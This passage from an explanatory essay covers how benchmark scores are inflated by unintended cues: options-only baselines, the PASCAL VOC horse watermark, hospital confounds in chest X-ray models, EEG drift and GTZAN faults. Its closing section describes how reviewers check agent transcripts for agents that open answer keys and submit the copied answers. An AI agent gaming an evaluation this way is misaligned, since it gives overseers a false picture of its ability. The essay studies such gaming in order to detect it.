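Multiple-choice questions allow a more drastic test, in which the model sees only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question on MMMU-Pro, a successor to MMMU with ten options per question. On SuperGPQA, a set of advanced questions in science and other specialist fields, accuracy is 34%, where guessing would give 10%. The paper suggests that language models may be making the problem worse, because benchmark makers now use them to write extra wrong options. If so, this is the same problem as in Story Cloze, except that language models wrote the wrong answers.

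A model can also get a high options-only score by using knowledge to infer the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also recognize that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. *BenchMarker* treats the second route, which takes real knowledge, as less of a problem. To tell the two apart, it asks models to guess the missing question and has another model check whether they guessed right.

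*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared the reasoning that models write out with and without the question, and found that they often use the same strategies in both cases. This is some direct evidence that models rely on such strategies even when they can see the full question. It is not conclusive, because a model that writes down an elimination strategy may not have needed it.

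Some new benchmarks include these controls. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark for image and text, and runs models once without the image and once without the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each item in four ways: complete, without the question, without the image, and with only the answer options.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual intuition, gave a model three attempts at each of 522 tasks without showing it the pictures. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. These results look like luck. If about 77 of the tasks were coin tosses and the rest were impossible without the picture, we would expect the model to pass 67 at least once and about ten every time, which is more than it managed. One pass had a different cause, which balancing the answers would not have caught: the answer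 could be guessed from the question. It asked what recent process had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model replied that it was a flash flood or a mudflow.

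## Explanation methods and the horse photographs of PASCAL VOC

A partial-input baseline can expose a cue only in a part of the input that somebody decides to test. Researchers tried answering questions without the photographs because the photographs were obviously supposed to matter, but nobody had a similar reason to test the bottom left corner of a picture of a horse. Researchers found the source tag there with an explanation method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a system's answer. Using such a method doesn't require guessing the cue in advance, but somebody still has to look at the result and see that something is wrong.

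### Photographs chosen to avoid bias

PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition in recognising objects in photographs, ran until 2012. The 2007 edition had 9,963 photographs and 20 classes of object. For each class, a system ranked the test photographs by its confidence that they contained such an object. Its score was the average precision, which reaches 100% when every photograph containing such an object ranks above all the others.

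The organisers took care to limit bias. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2010) explain that the 2006 collection included pictures that researchers had taken to show particular objects, which therefore tended to be large, well lit and central. For 2007, a program downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, picking at random from the results for many different search words. The organisers removed near-duplicates and described the collection as "unbiased", in the sense that nobody had taken the pictures for object recognition. They reported one small bias, an excess of Christmas trees, which arose because Flickr listed recent photographs first and the download took place in January.

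However, photographers have their own habits. A fifth of the horse pictures carried the source tag, usually at the bottom left, and all of them came from the same horse-themed website. When the organisers discussed why systems were good at locating horses, they mentioned that one photographer had taken many of the horse pictures at a single gymkhana, a riding event. These may well be the tagged pictures, but the organisers did not mention a tag.

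The organisers also had evidence that systems might be exploiting peculiarities of the collection. Nine systems trained on the 2007 photographs were also run on the 2006 test set, and all nine did worse there, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The organisers suggested that either the 2007 photographs were not varied enough or the systems had adapted to quirks in them.

Examining the systems' mistakes exposed some of the cues they relied on. For example, images of rooms without chairs ranked high in the search for chairs, so the organisers concluded that systems were probably recognising the rooms. The same check would not have exposed the tag, because relying on it caused no mistakes on the test set.

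### What a Fisher vector classifier does

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, reported the tag nine years after the photographs' release. They were comparing a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image recognition system that works from statistics about small patches of a picture. It goes through four steps:

1. Take overlapping patches from all over a grey copy of the photograph, and describe each patch by the direction and strength of the edges in it.
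2. Compare the patches with 256 typical kinds of patch, worked out beforehand from the training photographs. For each kind, record how far the photograph's patches differ from it on average and how much they vary. These numbers make up the Fisher vector.
3. Do this for the whole photograph, for three horizontal strips and for four quarters, and join the eight lists of numbers.
4. Multiply each number by a weight learned from the training photographs, and add up the results. A high total means "horse".

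With 80 numbers describing each patch, a photograph becomes a list of 2 × 80 × 256 × 8 = 327,680 numbers. The list describes the texture of the bottom left quarter, where the lettering of a tag produces distinctive edges, but it doesn't directly describe whole animals. In a 2019 follow-up study, Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that splitting the picture into regions encouraged the classifier to rely on such cues. They also blame the small and rather uniform training set.

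The neural network was first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. Its mean score across the 20 classes was 72%, compared with 60% for the Fisher vector classifier. It led by 24 points on sheep but by only about one on horses, 81.6% to 80.5%. Someone who saw only these scores might have concluded that the older system was good at recognizing horses.

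### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

The team examined both systems using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a system's output among the pixels of the picture. It is easiest to explain for a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. Write $z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is the input and $w_{ij}$ its weight. The method starts with the output and works backwards. If neuron $j$ has been assigned a share $R_j$ of the output, it passes this share down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

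$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Each neuron passes down exactly as much as it received, so the shares of all the pixels $p$ add up to the output $f(x)$:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

In this invented example, a picture is reduced to three parts and the network has two neurons, A and B. The output is twice the value of A plus the value of B.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the tag | 3 | 0 |
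| Contribution of the horse | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of the grass | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the neuron | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the output | 8 | 2 |

The output is 10. The tag supplied three quarters of neuron A's value, so it gets three quarters of 8, which is 6. The horse gets a quarter of 8 and half of 2, which makes 3. The grass gets the remaining 1. Colouring each part of the picture by its share gives a heatmap in which the tag would be the brightest spot.

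Without the tag, neuron A would have a value of 1 and the output would be 4. The drop of 6 equals the tag's share, but only because this example is so simple. Neurons in real networks usually pass on nothing when their total is negative, so removing part of a picture can change the output by more or less than that part's share. Positive and negative contributions can also nearly cancel out, which makes the fractions in the formula very large. To limit this, practical versions add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

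For the Fisher vector classifier, the team worked back from the weighted sum to the patches and spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels. These heatmaps are blurrier than the network's. To test them, the team replaced parts of the pictures with random content, starting with the parts that had the largest shares. The classifier's output fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order. This is a fairly weak test, but it shows that the heatmaps contain information about what the classifier uses.

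### Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car

On a horse photograph with a tag, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was almost entirely in the bottom left corner. The team found the tag only when the heatmaps led them to look closely at that corner.

A heatmap only estimates which parts of an image a classifier relies on, so the researchers tested the tag's effect directly. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it found one after they pasted in the tag.

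These two edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap. Damage to the picture might explain the effect of removing the tag, but not why the classifier labeled a car as a horse when the tag was added. Two examples don't show how much the tag mattered across the test set, so Lapuschkin and colleagues compared horse pictures with and without it. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures. The network did about as well with or without the tag, though it should also have done better on tagged pictures if they were simply easier, for instance because the photographer liked clear side views.

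The tag can't account for most of the classifier's score on horses, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of the untagged ones were taken at riding competitions, where the classifier used the hurdles. It relied on surroundings for other classes too, recognising boats mainly by the water below them. When the team showed it a shipwreck on dry land, it classified the wreck as an aeroplane.

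### Was the classifier a competition winner?

Retellings have exaggerated the story. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that "the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition" recognised horses by the watermark. Both belonged to the team that found the watermark, so readers have had good reason to believe them.

The classifier did not win the 2007 contest. According to *Analyzing Classifiers*, the team trained it themselves, using a software toolkit that accompanied a study published four years after the contest. The winning entry, from the French research institute INRIA, had the best score in 19 of the 20 classes. The winning team's talk, *Learning Object Representations for Visual Object Class Recognition*, describes a different kind of classifier. The entry most similar to the classifier with the tag problem also used a Fisher representation,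 but it came third in 17 classes and first in only one.

The winners of later years don't fit either. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015), a retrospective by the organisers, describes the winning classification systems of 2009, 2010 and 2012, and each used another method.

The team analysed a state-of-the-art system of its type. *The devil is in the details* (Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues, 2011), the study behind the toolkit, compared five ways of summarising image patches while keeping the rest of the system the same. Fisher vectors did best on the 2007 photographs, with a mean score of 61.7%. The version with the tag problem had a median score of 59.0% across the classes, slightly above the 2007 winner's 57.5%. It would have been a strong entry in 2007, but it had the benefit of four more years of research. By 2016, neural networks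 had overtaken the whole approach.

The real winner may also have used the tag, though nobody seems to have checked. It learned from the same photographs and also combined descriptions of small patches with a grid that recorded roughly where they were. The case therefore shows that a system could get a leading score on this benchmark while relying partly on the tag, but it is not evidence that the tag decided a contest.

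### Clustering the heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a cue that affects only some pictures is easy to miss. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. If a system recognises some horses by their bodies and others by a tag, the two sets of heatmaps should look different, so a person needs to inspect only a few examples from each group.

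The procedure first shrinks every heatmap for a class to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a table with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number of groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

$$L=D-W,$$

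which are numbers that summarise how the links hang together. If the heatmaps fall into four sets with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real sets usually have a few stray links, so the procedure looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (The study used a rescaled version of $L$, so that it could compare classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles, and two for the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one group. The tag covers too few pixels to affect the similarity between two photographs much, but it strongly affects the heatmaps of a system that relies on it.

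By then the team knew about the tag, so finding it again only confirmed that the procedure worked. The neural network was a real test. Its heatmaps for aeroplanes included a small group with bright top and bottom edges, which led the team to discover that the network was using the padding around the photographs. The team had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

The researchers had made this padding themselves, by repeating the pixels along each photograph's border. To confirm that the network used it as a cue for aeroplanes, they filled the same space in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. Noise could disturb a network for many reasons, so their second experiment is more convincing. They took pictures without aeroplanes and padded them with a suitable plain colour, which raised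 the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, which need it at the sides. This fits the explanation, since photographs of aeroplanes in flight often have only sky above and below the aeroplane.

The network could still recognise aeroplanes by their shape and did not depend mainly on the padding. But *Analyzing Classifiers* had concluded from the earlier heatmaps that neural networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context, and the same network turned out to be an exception.

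### What heatmaps miss

Neither cue stood out in the averages. The 2016 study measured how much each system relied on an object's surroundings by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, boats had the highest ratio, at 1.08. Horses ranked only eighth of the 20 classes, at 0.40, probably because most horse pictures had no tag. For the neural network, aeroplanes had the lowest ratio, at 0.09, so anyone using its ratios to decide where to look would have checked aeroplanes last.

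Clustering the heatmaps helps find cues that affect a minority of pictures, but it can miss a cue that affects nearly all of them, because the heatmaps then look alike. For example, the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on empty sky to recognise aeroplanes, but this hardly showed in the eigenvalues. The team noticed it when they looked at a map of the individual heatmaps.

A heatmap also shows where a system found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A bright patch on a sheep could mean that the system recognised its outline or only the texture of its wool. Cues without a definite location are even harder to identify. If every picture from one hospital is slightly darker, for example, there is no particular region for the heatmap to highlight.

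Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted cues in training images, so that they knew which models relied on them, and examined whether several types of explanation would reveal that reliance to somebody who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a cue in models that did not use it.

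The results do not contradict the PASCAL VOC findings. A tag and a strip of padding are both easy to see once a heatmap highlights them, and the team confirmed each by changing the pictures. But the study means that unremarkable heatmaps are weak evidence that a system does not rely on spurious cues. The false alarms are a reason to check a suspicious heatmap by editing the picture, as was done with the car.

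### Later finds in ImageNet and unsupervised models

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues from the same group extended the clustering approach to ImageNet, which has too many images for anyone to realistically inspect every heatmap by eye. They found that the cues networks had learned there also included watermarks.

In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for similar cues in unsupervised models, which learn from data without being given the right answers for a particular task. Other developers then build systems on top of these models. A cue is harder to trace in such a system because the developers who see the final score may not have trained the part that relies on it.

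One of the models had learned from medical images and their captions. When the researchers used it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, they found it was responding partly to writing on the images. Another model, used in factory inspection, had to spot defective products after seeing only good ones. It relied on fine pixel noise, and it missed more defects when the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method that smoothed the noise away.

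## Tests on new data in medicine, brain recordings and music

Researchers can also check whether a score depends on how the data was collected by testing the same system on data collected differently. They may take X-rays from a different hospital, or repeat an experiment with the pictures in a different order, and see whether the score drops. In the notation used earlier, they are estimating $L_U-L_D$, the extra error outside the original collection. A test for unintended cues has to change the collection procedure on purpose, whereas Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

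A system's score can fall on new data even if the system didn't rely on a cue, because the new hospital may have sicker patients or doctors who use a diagnosis more loosely. A system that does rely on a cue can keep its score if the new data contain the same cue. The most convincing tests therefore change only the suspected cue.

These tests take a lot of work. To test one set of chest X-ray models, Google Research had panels of board-certified radiologists agree on labels for thousands of images (*Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*). One clean test with brain recordings took more than sixty hours of a single volunteer's time. The tests also need someone who knows the subject well enough to decide what to change.

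### A radiologist-level score

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program labelled the images for 14 conditions by searching the radiologists' written reports. In *CheXNet* (November 2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues presented a neural network that beat the best published results on all 14. They also said it detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists.

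That comparison used 420 images, which four radiologists at Stanford labelled independently. The measure was the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are right, and $R$ is the share of pneumonia cases that the reader finds, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them scored 0.442. The 95% interval for CheXNet's lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the lead may have been very small. Nobody had an independent record of which patients had pneumonia. The team scored each reader by agreement with the other four, so each radiologist's score depended partly on agreement with CheXNet. The low scores mean that the readers often disagreed. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that the radiologists also had to work without the patient's history or a side view.

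All 420 images came from the same collection as the training images, so the comparison could not show how CheXNet would do at another hospital.

### Wrong labels and chest drains

On 18 December 2017, about a month after CheXNet appeared, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published a blog post about problems in ChestX-ray14, having looked at its images. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces one of his figures, a set of X-rays labelled as showing atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, with boxes around those whose label he thought wrong or doubtful. He later reviewed about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a collection of bone X-rays for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). In *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*, Health Imaging quotes his explanation that the people who develop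 such datasets are disconnected from the people who use them.

A wrong label is a different problem from an unintended cue. If the errors are random, they lower every system's score. If the labelling program makes the same mistake repeatedly, a system can learn the mistake and score higher on the test set for doing so.

Oakden-Rayner also found a cue in the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, a condition in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Many of these X-rays showed patients who already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to let the air out. A drain is much easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, so a system could do well on the benchmark by looking for drains and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

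CheXNet had the best published score on pneumothorax, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.889. The AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One example image in the CheXNet paper shows a patient with a pneumothorax and a chest tube. According to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the score.

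The test requires X-rays of patients without drains. Using X-rays from another hospital isn't enough, because doctors there insert drains too, so somebody has to sort the images by hand. Other researchers have since labeled drains and other tubes in public X-ray collections, which makes the test easier to run.

### Models that recognise the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks with the same design as CheXNet to detect pneumonia. They used X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a third collection, from Indiana, only for testing.

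| AUC for pneumonia | New images from the training hospitals | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Training on both collections hardly improved the network's ability to tell which patients within a hospital had pneumonia. When the team scored it on each training hospital separately, it got 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It looks by far the best, and seems to lose the most in Indiana, only when the two training hospitals are scored together.

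The score of 0.931 came from mixing the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a system can do well by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let $a$ be the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the remaining images that come from the NIH. A random pneumonia image then outranks a random other image with probability $ab$. If both come from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half, so

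$$\text{AUC}=ab+\tfrac12\,[\,a(1-b)+(1-a)b\,]=\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In the two collections as a whole, $a$ is 0.91 and $b$ is 0.80, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule, which uses nothing in the images, on their test set and got 0.861.

A network has to identify the hospital from the image, and this turned out to be easy. One that the team trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of both NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but it didn't need the token, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Another network sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai images by whether they came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards, without a mistake. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed.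 The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

In their best experiment, they controlled the cue directly. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and the internal test images for each set had the same division as its training images.

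| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the highest internal score had the lowest score in Indiana. The hospitals differ in ways that could affect a comparison. Indiana's patients were all outpatients, and Mount Sinai's labels counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. These differences are the same in every row, so they can't explain why the gap between internal and Indiana scores widens and narrows with the cue. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The rise in the internal scores is much more certain than the fall in the external ones.

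### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

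Developers had usually published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, so the team had to rebuild them. According to the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they trained and audited hundreds. The positive training images came from a set of 408 X-rays that other people had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from ChestX-ray14. The rebuilt model did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

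DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencian images, expecting fewer misleading cues because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These models also did well on test images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere, and simpler models had the same gap. The team checked whether differences between the positive cases could explain it. The journal figures may have shown unusually clear cases, while laboratory tests had identified the Spanish positives, who included patients whose lungs looked normal. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

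Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, among other things, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by a factor of about a million ($e^{13.85}$). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This test used only one pair of images, but the change is very large and the control is good. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) later found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness can also serve as cues. These depend on the machine and its settings, and cropping can't remove them.

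DeGrave and colleagues warn that external tests can also miss cues. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, and the networks could also do this on the other dataset. If COVID-19 patients are more often men in both datasets, a detector can use sex as a cue and keep its score. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from recognising the disease. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared, but not how much of the rest came from cues that both datasets share, so "a minority" is only a reasonable inference.

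Few developers ran even the simple external test. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of COVID-19* found that seven of 23 studies tested a model on data from an independent source, including only one of the 11 that used chest X-rays. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* describes a more thorough trial of a CT model at five institutions. The model became significantly worse at marking diseased areas and at grading how likely COVID-19 was, but it could still trace the outline of the lungs, so the new scans were not simply unreadable to it.

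### Reading objects from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017) reported that a neural network could tell from EEG recordings which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In an earlier version of the work, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016) had reached about 40% with fewer electrodes and cited a previous best of 29% with twelve classes.

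Six people each saw 2,000 photographs in what experimenters call a block design:

1. The screen showed 50 photographs of one class in a row, for half a second each.
2. It then went black for ten seconds, and the next class began.
3. After ten classes the person took a break, and there were four such sessions.
4. The team put 80% of the photographs into the training set and split the rest between a test set and a validation set for tuning.

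Experimenters use blocks because grouping similar stimuli gives a stronger signal. The problem here was the split between training and test data, which placed each test recording within the same 25 seconds as about 40 training recordings with the same label. EEG voltages also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the skin. A classifier could learn the voltage level at a certain moment and use it to identify the block, and therefore the class.

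Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, repeated the experiment with one volunteer, once in blocks and once with all the photographs in random order. They then gave the random-order recordings false labels, treating the first 50 as one class, the next 50 as another, and so on. The recordings in each false class were linked only by when they were made, not by what the photographs showed.

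| Accuracy without filtering (chance is 2.5%) | Network type used in 2017 | Support vector machine (a simpler classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, true classes | 63.1% | 100.0% |
| Random order, true classes | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Random order, false classes based on time | 76.7% | 100.0% |

The classifiers could identify when a recording was made, but not what the person had seen. They might have failed on pictures shown in random order because the pictures changed too quickly for the brain to respond clearly, but that can't explain the perfect scores in the third row, on classes that don't exist.

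Li and colleagues also examined the original recordings. The 2017 network still reached 92.9% accuracy when they gave it a single millisecond of signal from a random moment, far too little to follow the brain's response to a picture. Filtering out slow changes cut its accuracy from about 93% to 32%. The 2017 paper had described such a filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and they had not applied it. Li and colleagues also trained the network on five people and tested it on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. This result is weaker evidence, because a real response to a picture may also differ between people.

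### The reply and a larger experiment

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues agreed that slow drift had inflated the 2017 result. With proper filtering, the 2017 network scored at most 21.8%. Their newer network reached 48.8% using only fast signals, between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They argued that most of this accuracy came from a real response to the pictures.

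Their main evidence came from the ten-second gaps between blocks. If the classifiers were detecting when a recording was made, they should label a recording of the black screen as the class just before or after it. The classifiers did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, where chance is 5%. The team also repeated the random-order experiment with false classes, and got at most 19.6% accuracy on their unaltered recordings. The same type of network had reached about 53% on the recordings from Li and colleagues. The team blamed the difference on Li's sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in their own. They argued that bored volunteers stop paying attention, which leaves little except drift in the signal. They also objected to the title *Training on the test set?*, which they read as an accusation of misconduct.

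The reply gives good reason to think that drift was worse in Li's recordings, but it doesn't establish that the remaining 48.8% comes from seeing the pictures. A filter removes slow voltages, but other slow changes can survive it. For example, a volunteer who tenses a muscle for half a minute changes the strength of the fast signals for a whole block. When Palazzo and colleagues showed pictures in random order themselves, their methods scored from 2.1% to 3.0% on the true classes, and none was meaningfully better than chance. They say that this design suppresses the brain's response. It may, but then the only evidence for their method comes from recordings in which class and time coincide.

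Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, tested whether far more data would help. They showed one man 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, each lasting most of a working day. The best classifier got 5.1% right, about twice the chance rate, and the type of network used in 2017 got 2.2%. Inattention is a poor explanation for the low accuracy, because the researchers gave him breaks, paused after each photograph, and checked that his brain responded to the images in all 100 runs.

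Ahmed and colleagues also describe a failed fix. Another team had recorded each person twice, using one session for training and the other for testing. But both sessions showed the classes in the same order, and the signal drifted similarly enough each time that the class could still be predicted from the drift. When the sessions used different orders, accuracy fell to chance.

### Repeated pictures and alphabetical letters

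In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025), Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind described a related flaw in studies that used a popular EEG dataset from Stanford. The dataset has recordings of ten people looking at 72 pictures in six categories, with each picture shown 72 times. They found 19 papers that used it to decode the categories. In 18 of them, recordings of the same picture appeared in both the training and test data, so a system could recognise the individual picture without learning what the pictures in a category had in common. In two of the 18, the researchers had noticed the danger and limited the repetition. The 2017 team had avoided this mistake by keeping all recordings of a photograph together.

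Kilgallen and colleagues trained each model once and tested it twice, on new recordings of familiar pictures and on recordings of unfamiliar ones. The comparison is clean because the model, people and equipment were the same in both tests. The usual procedure, testing on familiar pictures, had overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%. The more accurate a model seemed, the more its score was inflated, and the improvements that six later papers had reported over the original study appeared to vanish. When the researchers sorted the pictures into meaningless categories, the models could also "decode" those categories if the pictures were familiar.

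Only seven of the 19 papers came with code or a description detailed enough to repeat the work. The fix requires no new recordings, only keeping some pictures out of training altogether. Siskind also worked on both earlier studies that used random order, so the three critiques are not fully independent. However, the false-category tests are easy for others to repeat.

The block problem has not gone away. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a dataset in which people wrote, or imagined writing, one letter many times before moving on to the next. A classifier often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters with similar shapes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were also recorded close together in time, and the classifier may have relied on that timing.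 Nobody has yet confirmed this with a random-order recording, but checking which answers a system confuses is an easy way to spot such a cue.

### Music genres

George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced the GTZAN dataset in 2002. It has 1,000 half-minute excerpts of music in ten genres, such as blues, disco and metal, and a system has to name the genre of each. A decade later Bob Sturm listened to the excerpts and found repeats, wrong labels and distorted sound, which he catalogued in *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013). By then at least 100 published works had used GTZAN, making it the most-used public dataset for the task, and Sturm found few signs that their authors knew about the faults.

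Sturm tested five systems and found that the faults did not affect them all in the same way. This weakens some researchers' defence of the rankings, which was that every system faced the same faults. For example, if the same excerpt is in both the training and test sets, a system that looks up the most similar training excerpt will always get it right, while one that has learned a general description of each genre gains much less. Wrong labels cause another problem, because a system that really recognised genres would disagree with them and could never score 100%.

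In 2014 Sturm proposed a test of whether a system bases its answers on the music, which correcting the catalogue would not reveal. He modelled it on Pfungst's experiments and named it after the horse. He altered recordings slightly, much as a listener does by adjusting the tone controls on a stereo. Such changes don't alter a song's genre, so a system that recognises genres should give the same answer. Sturm tried this on three state-of-the-art systems and found that he could ruin or improve their scores, depending on which changes he chose.

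The test takes little work because it needs no new recordings, and anyone can judge whether the alteration matters by listening. It doesn't identify the cue the system relies on, which might be a real musical quality, such as the sound of a distorted guitar, used in a way that breaks down easily. Either way, the system's score on the original recordings overstates how well it would do on the same music played through different equipment.

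Sturm advised researchers to keep using GTZAN with its faults in mind, and they did keep using it. MARBLE, a collection of benchmarks for music models, came out in 2023, 21 years after GTZAN and about ten years after the catalogue. It still includes GTZAN, with a split that leaves out known faults.

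## Inspecting submissions, code and transcripts

Sturm's altered recordings could ruin a music system's score without showing what the system had relied on. Some systems record how they reached an answer, and a reviewer can read that record.

What reviewers can inspect depends on the benchmark. In a prediction contest, they can read the entrant's code. If a model repairs software, they can compare its patch, a list of the lines it changed, with the programmers' repair. If the system is an agent, a language model that works in many steps by running commands, editing files and sometimes searching the web, they can read a transcript of those steps. They can also examine the harness, the software that presents the tasks, runs the agent's actions and records the score, to see which files the agent could open.

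To tell solving from copying, a reviewer may have to establish three things:

1. The answer was within reach. The code, files and network settings show this, even without a transcript.
2. The system obtained the answer and used it. A transcript can show an agent opening the answer and then submitting the same thing. A matching patch is weaker evidence, because two programmers may well repair a simple bug with the same line.
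3. The system would have failed without it. To find this out, somebody has to put the answer out of reach and run the test again.

An answer key does not affect scores if no agent opens it, and an agent that looks up a fix might have solved the task without it. Most of the percentages that auditors publish measure how often agents looked up answers. Readers easily mistake them for how often agents succeeded only because they looked, which can make a score seem more inflated than it is.

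### Hidden answers in a pet adoption contest

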